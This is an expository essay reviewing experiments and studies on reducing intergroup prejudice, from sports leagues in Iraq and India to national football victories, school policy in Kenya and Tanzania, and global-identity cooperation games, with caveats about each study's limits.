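In 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 eleven-year-old boys, all strangers to one another, to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups, and for about a week neither group knew of the other. Within each group the boys swam and hiked together, and the groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The researchers, posing as camp staff, then set the groups against each other in a tournament with medals and pocket knives as prizes. The groups burned each other's flags, raided each other's cabins and got into fights.

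The researchers first brought the groups together for meals and films, but the boys threw food at each other. So the researchers arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The water supply failed, and a truck that was supposed to fetch lunch would not start until boys from both groups pulled it with a rope. Over several days the hostility faded. Eagles rose from 6.4 to 36.4 percent of the friends the Rattlers chose, and Rattlers rose from 7.5 to 23.2 percent of the friends the Eagles chose. Some favouritism remained, since boys who ignored the division would have chosen about half their friends from the other group.

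This was a single camp with no comparison group, run by people who knew what they hoped to see. Gina Perry's book *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes a camp that Sherif had run in New York State the year before, where the boys made friends before he divided them. The staff played tricks to start a feud, but the boys suspected the staff and stayed friends, and Sherif ended the study early. In 1983 Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer reported that competition between patrols of English Scouts who already knew each other well produced little hostility. In both cases the boys belonged to one group before anyone divided them. These cases count against the idea that competition always breeds hatred, but they are encouraging for attempts to widen the group, since an existing common identity may stop a quarrel from starting.

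Lutfy Diab ran a similar camp near Beirut in 1963, with Christian and Muslim boys in each of the two teams. The boys fought along team lines rather than religious ones, and the fighting became so serious that he stopped the study. Within days, the new teams had come to matter more than the old religious division, but they had also given the boys new opponents.

### Christian and Muslim footballers in Iraq

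Sherif's boys had no real grievances, but many Iraqi Christians did. When the Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. Mousa, in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, invited Christian amateur football teams in two towns to join two-month leagues, and 42 of the area's roughly 45 teams took part. Each team had to accept three extra players, and Mousa randomly chose which teams received Muslims and which received more Christians. The added players were equally skilled, and league rules gave them about the same playing time. All the Muslims had also fled the Islamic State, so no Christian had to play beside a possible collaborator.

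Mousa then recorded what the Christian players did, mostly without relying on what they said about Muslims:

| What a Christian player could do | Effect of having had Muslim teammates |
| --- | --- |
| Vote for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize | Up 26 percentage points |
| Agree to join a mixed team next season | Up 13 points |
| Train with Muslims every week, six months later | Up 49 points |
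| Attend a mixed dinner with dancing | No detectable change |
| Use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in Mosul | No detectable change |
| Give $1 to a charity that served both religions instead of to a church | No detectable change |

Some of the players who still trained with Muslims were keeping their old teammates, but 15 percent of the mixed teams also recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood. Players from mixed teams agreed more strongly that ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, but they were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before.

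The actions that changed all involved people from local football, while those that didn't mostly involved strangers. But the actions also differed in difficulty. Voting for a fair-minded opponent takes a moment, while eating in Mosul meant a 40-minute drive to a city the players had fled. The study had fewer than 500 players, so a small change in behaviour towards strangers could also have gone undetected. In an analysis Mousa had not planned in advance, players on mixed teams that reached the final became more tolerant of Muslim strangers. Winning together may explain this, but it could also be a chance result from a handful of teams.

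Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) ran a similar test in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of riots between Christians and Muslims. They offered young men a 16-week computer course and randomly assigned them to mixed or single-religion classes. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in them did discriminate less than men in the single-religion classes, but mainly because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination compared with taking no course. Mousa looked for the same pattern in Iraq and found no sign that players on all-Christian teams had become more prejudiced.

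### Teammates and opponents in India

Matt Lowe (2021) used cricket leagues to separate the effects of playing with people from those of playing against them. He recruited 1,261 young men in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, and randomly chose 800 to play in month-long leagues. He also randomized whether a man's team came from one caste or several, and which castes his opponents belonged to.

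Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and favoured their own caste less when they voted on rewards for other players. They also did better in a trading exercise in which people could gain by swapping goods with men of other castes. Men with more opponents from other castes generally had fewer dealings with other castes and missed more chances to trade. Joining a league still narrowed the gaps between castes, because the good effects of playing together outweighed the bad effects of playing against each other.

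In Iraq, Mousa found no harm from playing against members of the other group. Matches between mixed and all-Christian teams produced no more yellow or red cards than other matches. The two results may differ because the Iraqi players were all refugees, or because cards record only the worst behaviour on the field.

League organisers can apply Lowe's result by mixing the groups in conflict within each team. A tournament between a Christian team and a Muslim one would do the opposite. Lowe later helped to run two-week camps for Hindu and Muslim boys in West Bengal, which combined sport, shared rituals and civic lessons. Boys randomly assigned to a camp afterwards favoured their own religion less and were more willing to mix with people of the other religion.

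Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green (2019) looked for every experiment that randomly assigned people to have contact with another group and measured the results at least a day later. They found only 27. Contact usually reduced prejudice, but it reduced ethnic and racial prejudice considerably less than prejudice towards, for example, disabled people. None of the 27 tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, who hold most of the power in any country.

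### Schools in Kenya and Tanzania

Governments can decide what language children learn and what history schools teach. Kenya and Tanzania made very different choices after independence. Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, made Swahili the language of government and primary schools, had children learn a common national history, and abolished the hereditary chiefs. Kenya taught young children in local languages, and its early presidents gave jobs and public money to their own ethnic groups.

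In *Tribe or Nation?*, economist Edward Miguel (2004) compared a rural district in western Kenya with a nearby one in western Tanzania. Both had many ethnic groups and similar geography, and colonial officials had drawn the border without regard to either. In both districts, parents and villagers raised much of the money for their schools. Areas of average ethnic diversity in the Kenyan district raised 25 percent less per pupil than areas with a single ethnic group, while in the Tanzanian district the difference was close to zero. Miguel found the same contrast in school buildings and the upkeep of wells.

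If Tanzania's policies caused this difference, a common identity can lead people on a large scale to do what Habyarimana and colleagues' players in Kampala did only when someone could see or punish them. But Miguel compared only two districts and had no records from before the policies began, so he could not show that the districts were alike beforehand. He called the evidence suggestive. Nyerere also ran a one-party state, and between 1973 and 1976 his government moved millions of rural people into planned villages, often by force. Swahili lessons and forced resettlement were both meant to build a nation, and Miguel could not tell from his comparison which of the government's policies helped the schools.

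A resettlement programme in Indonesia is a better test of what happens when people from many groups have to live together. In the 1980s the government moved about two million volunteers from crowded islands to hundreds of new villages, so hastily that the ethnic mix of each village depended a lot on chance. Samuel Bazzi and colleagues (2019) found that in villages with many small groups, people were more likely to speak the national language at home and to marry outside their group. In villages with a few large groups, people became more attached to their own group. This agrees with the simulation by Montrey and Shultz, in which favouritism weakened as the number of groups rose. It is therefore hard to widen the group in a country with two large groups, such as Rwanda or Burundi.

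### National teams and ethnic identity

A win by the national football team gives a whole country something to celebrate together, on a date that no government chooses. *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2019) tests whether such wins in sub-Saharan Africa change how strongly people identify with their nation rather than their ethnic group. It uses a large survey that asks about this, and compares people interviewed in the 15 days after an official match with people interviewed in the same country in the 15 days before it.

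*Correction to “Building Nations through Shared Experiences”* (Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante, 2024) gives new figures after other economists pointed out mistakes in the data. A victory lowers the share of people who put their ethnic group first by 4.2 percentage points, from about 14.5 to 10 percent. This is a fall of 29 percent, compared with 37 percent in the original paper. The share who trust people of other ethnic groups rises by 14 points, or 30 percent, as in the original paper. Friendly matches make no difference. With the corrected data, draws seem to work almost as well as victories, so following the team together may matter more than winning.

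Two weeks is a short time, and the survey cannot show how long the feeling lasted. Beating a rival also lowered ethnic identification by 7 points more than beating a team that was not a rival, so part of the unity came from defeating a particular opponent.

The team also tested whether football reduces violence by comparing countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly missed out, since luck often decides which do. Across 109 such cases, the countries that qualified had about 8 percent fewer violent conflicts and protests in the next 25 weeks. The margin of error around the corrected estimate runs from almost no change to a fall of about 14 percent.

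This finding is disputed. Delpeyrou and Bertoli (2024), in a replication also titled *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, reported 41 errors in the selection of the 109 cases. After removing these, they found much weaker evidence that qualifying reduces conflict, and in several versions of the analysis the effect was no longer statistically significant. Campante and colleagues replied that most of the supposed errors were reasonable differences in method, and that their main results survived the proposed changes. Their own correction removed six cases and added six others. When they used the number of violent events instead of its logarithm, the effect was not statistically significant either. There is therefore better evidence that victories temporarily bring ethnic groups closer than that they reduce fighting.

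### Giving to the whole world

Nancy Buchan and her colleagues tested the largest possible group in *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*. They recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each person received 10 tokens, worth 50 US cents apiece in local purchasing power, and divided them between three accounts:

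- A token in the personal account was the participant's to keep.
- The researchers doubled each token in the local account and shared it equally among four people from the same area, so the giver got half a token back.
- They tripled each token in the world account and shared it equally among 12 people, made up of the same four and eight from two other countries. The giver got a quarter of a token back.

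A person who wanted the most money for himself would keep everything. Someone who cared only about the local group would choose the local account, because a token there brings its four members two tokens in total, while a token in the world account brings them one. But if all 12 people gave everything to the world account, each would end with 30 tokens, compared with 20 if they all gave to their local accounts and 10 if they all kept their tokens.

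The participants also said how close they felt to their local community, their country and the world as a whole. In every country, closeness to the world was lowest, yet it predicted generosity better than closeness to community or country. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) reports that people who identified most strongly with the world gave 1.77 more of their 10 tokens to the world account than those who identified with it least. They also gave 1.28 more tokens to a national account in a similar game, and 1.34 more to the local account when that was the only one on offer. People with a strong local identity gave no more than others at any level, and people with a strong national identity gave less to their local group.

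So feeling part of humanity did not come at the expense of neighbours, which had been one worry about a group that includes everyone. But nobody assigned these people an identity at random, so a campaign that taught everyone to say they felt close to the world might not make anyone more generous. Identification with the world predicted giving to the world account most strongly in Iran and did not predict it in Russia.

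People who identified strongly with the world also expected others to give more, and these expectations accounted for about 40 percent of the link between identifying with the world and giving to the world account. They predicted as accurately as anyone else how much their neighbours and compatriots would give, but overestimated what people around the world would give. If they learned how little others had given, they might give less the next time.

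A later study, *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, covered 11,063 people in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. People with a more global outlook cooperated more and distinguished less between compatriots and foreigners. Like the six-country study, it compared different kinds of people and did not try to change anyone.

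### Stronger nations and their neighbours

Critics of national identity expect a more united country to be more dangerous to its neighbours. The political scientist Andrew Bertoli (a different person from Simone Bertoli, who took part in the replication) tested this with football too. From 1958 to 2010, most countries had to qualify for the World Cup by finishing high enough in a group, and 142 countries qualified or missed out by two points or fewer. Before qualification, the countries that made it and those that missed out had started similar numbers of military disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force against another. According to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017), the countries that went to the World Cup then started many more disputes than those that did not.

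In an account of an earlier version of the study, Bertoli wrote that the difference was very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.01) and was largest in countries where football is the most popular sport and in non-democracies. Countries that had qualified also tended to have more violent disputes. Their median dispute scored 15 on a scale from 1 (a threat) to 20 (starting a war), compared with 11 for countries that had not qualified. Bertoli found the same pattern among 78 countries that had narrowly made or missed regional championships.

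World Cup opponents also clashed more often with each other after the tournament than before it. The number of pairs with at least one dispute rose from 9 to 14, and total disputes rose from 9 to 21, though numbers this small can change a lot by chance. Bertoli and George Yin later found a milder harm, to trade. Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018) reports that meeting in the group stage made two countries 12 percent more likely to have their trade with each other fall, and 17 percent more likely if football was the most popular sport in both.

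The famous example is the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, which broke out soon after their World Cup qualifying matches and killed a few thousand people in about four days. The two governments were already quarrelling over land and over Salvadoran migrants in Honduras, so football was more an occasion for the war than a cause. Something similar may be true of Bertoli's other cases. A surge of national feeling might lead a government to act on an existing dispute, but might not lead a government without one to start a conflict.

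National team victories may also increase hostility to foreigners living in the country. Leah Rosenzweig and Yang-Yang Zhou (2021) surveyed people in Kenya and Tanzania during the 2019 Africa Cup of Nations. Victories made people prouder of their country and closer to their compatriots, but also more negative about refugees. Presenting a victory as the work of a diverse team or as a success for all of Africa helped to counter this effect. Pinto (2024), in *Sports nationalism and xenophobia*, used German data and also concluded that international matches cause hostility to immigrants. But Campante and colleagues found that African victories raised the share of people who disliked foreign neighbours by only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. Their margin of error still allows a rise of about 5 points, which would be a real harm, though smaller than the 14-point gain in trust between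 ethnic groups.

A country in the middle of a civil war might accept that trade. When Ivory Coast qualified for the 2006 World Cup, its players appealed on television for an end to the civil war, and both sides largely kept to a truce. But fighting broke out again after a disputed election in 2010, and about 3,000 people died. Rana's *The surprising link between the World Cup and conflict* describes a similar moment in Haiti, which qualified for the 2026 tournament, its first in 52 years. Gangs that control 90 percent of the capital joined in the celebrations but did not give up their territory afterwards.

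To keep the benefits and avoid the harms, Bertoli proposed that rival countries not play each other, and that organisers consider letting small regional blocs compete instead of nations. A Central American team that included Salvadorans and Hondurans would apply Lowe's lesson from cricket to states. But it would play against other blocs, and Bertoli's evidence gives some reason to worry that this would make the blocs more hostile to each other.

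### Expecting fairness

A common identity can also mislead the weaker members of the new group. Tamar Saguy, two colleagues and John Dovidio, who helped develop the common in-group identity model, showed this in *The Irony of Harmony* (2009). They randomly assigned participants to a powerful group, which would later divide course credits between the two groups, or to a group with no say. The groups first met and talked, some about what they had in common and others about how they differed.

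After the two groups talked about what they had in common, their members liked each other more, and the weaker group expected the powerful group to divide the credits more fairly. But the powerful group favoured itself about as much as it did after talking about differences.

Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arabs in Israel. Those with more Jewish friends thought Jews were fairer, and those who thought so were less supportive of efforts to change the position of Arabs. They may be right about their friends but wrong about parliament, employers or the police. A government that wants to avoid complaints could benefit from this, just as Rwanda's government benefits when nobody can count how many posts each ethnic group holds.

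The survey shows a correlation, which in larger surveys holds only on average. Tabea Hässler and colleagues (2020) studied 12,997 people in 69 countries and found that members of ethnic and sexual minorities who had more contact with the majority were generally less supportive of social change. Majority members with more contact were more supportive, so contact may win allies for a minority while making its own members less active. In both groups, people with more contact were also more willing to work together for equality.

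Julia Becker, Stephen Wright and colleagues (2013) found that friendly contact did not weaken disadvantaged people's willingness to protest if the person they met from the advantaged group said that the inequality between the groups was unjust. A common identity that includes an honest account of who has what is therefore less likely to mislead anyone, though the dominant group may find it less attractive for that reason.

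### Whether humanity needs an enemy

Every group in these tests except the one in Buchan's experiment had outsiders, and beating them sometimes supplied part of the unity. A group of all humans would lack that source of unity. Sherif had faced the same problem on a small scale. At a 1949 camp in Connecticut, he reduced hostility between two groups of boys by choosing a softball team from both and matching it against a team from outside. He gave up the method because he thought that uniting groups against an enemy only leads to larger conflicts. At Robbers Cave he used a broken water supply to unite the boys instead.

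The attacks of 11 September 2001 had a similar effect on a whole country. The common enemy brought most Americans closer together and pushed some out of the group. Robert Putnam re-interviewed Americans he had questioned a year earlier and found that they now trusted people of other races more. But the FBI recorded 481 hate crimes against Muslims in 2001, up from 28 the year before.

Perhaps something that isn't human could serve as the enemy without any person suffering. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested whether robots that take over human jobs could do this, in six studies with 3,312 people. People who worried more about robot workers were less prejudiced against other groups. Participants prompted to think about robot workers, for example by reading about automation, were more willing to accept people of other races and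 religions as leaders or relatives by marriage. In a simulated economy, they also paid workers from their own group and other groups more equally. The paper attributes the change to a stronger sense that all humans belong together.

In *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, a newspaper article on the research, Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) compared robots to the invading aliens in the film *Independence Day*. They wrote that humans will always separate "us" from "them", but are much more flexible about whom they put on each side.

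Automation has not had this effect outside the laboratory so far. The same researchers found more prejudice against outsiders in countries where automation was advancing fastest. The Institute for the Future of Work's summary, *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, gives their explanation. People feel solidarity with other humans when they picture a robot taking a particular person's job. But when jobs disappear gradually, because firms don't replace workers who leave, people see more competition for the remaining jobs and no obvious cause, and may blame other groups. The comparison of countries deserves more weight as a guide to what will happen, because it reflects how people live with automation, while the experiments measured what people said or did soon after thinking about robots. However, countries that automate quickly also differ in many other ways.

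Buchan's participants had no enemy, yet many felt some closeness to the world as a whole, and those who did gave more to a common fund for it. The feeling was weaker than attachment to a country, and few would die for it, but contributing to a fund does not require so strong an attachment.

A common danger may also unite groups to some extent, as a common enemy does. On 17 August 1999 an earthquake in north-western Turkey killed more than 17,000 people, and Greece, which had nearly gone to war with Turkey three years earlier, sent rescue teams. Three weeks later an earthquake hit Athens, and Turkey sent a team in return. That December Greece dropped its opposition to Turkey becoming a candidate for European Union membership. The two foreign ministers had started talks before the first earthquake, so the disasters increased public support for an existing policy. Greece and Turkey still disagree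 about their boundaries in the Aegean, but when earthquakes struck southern Turkey in February 2023, Greek rescuers arrived within a day or so.
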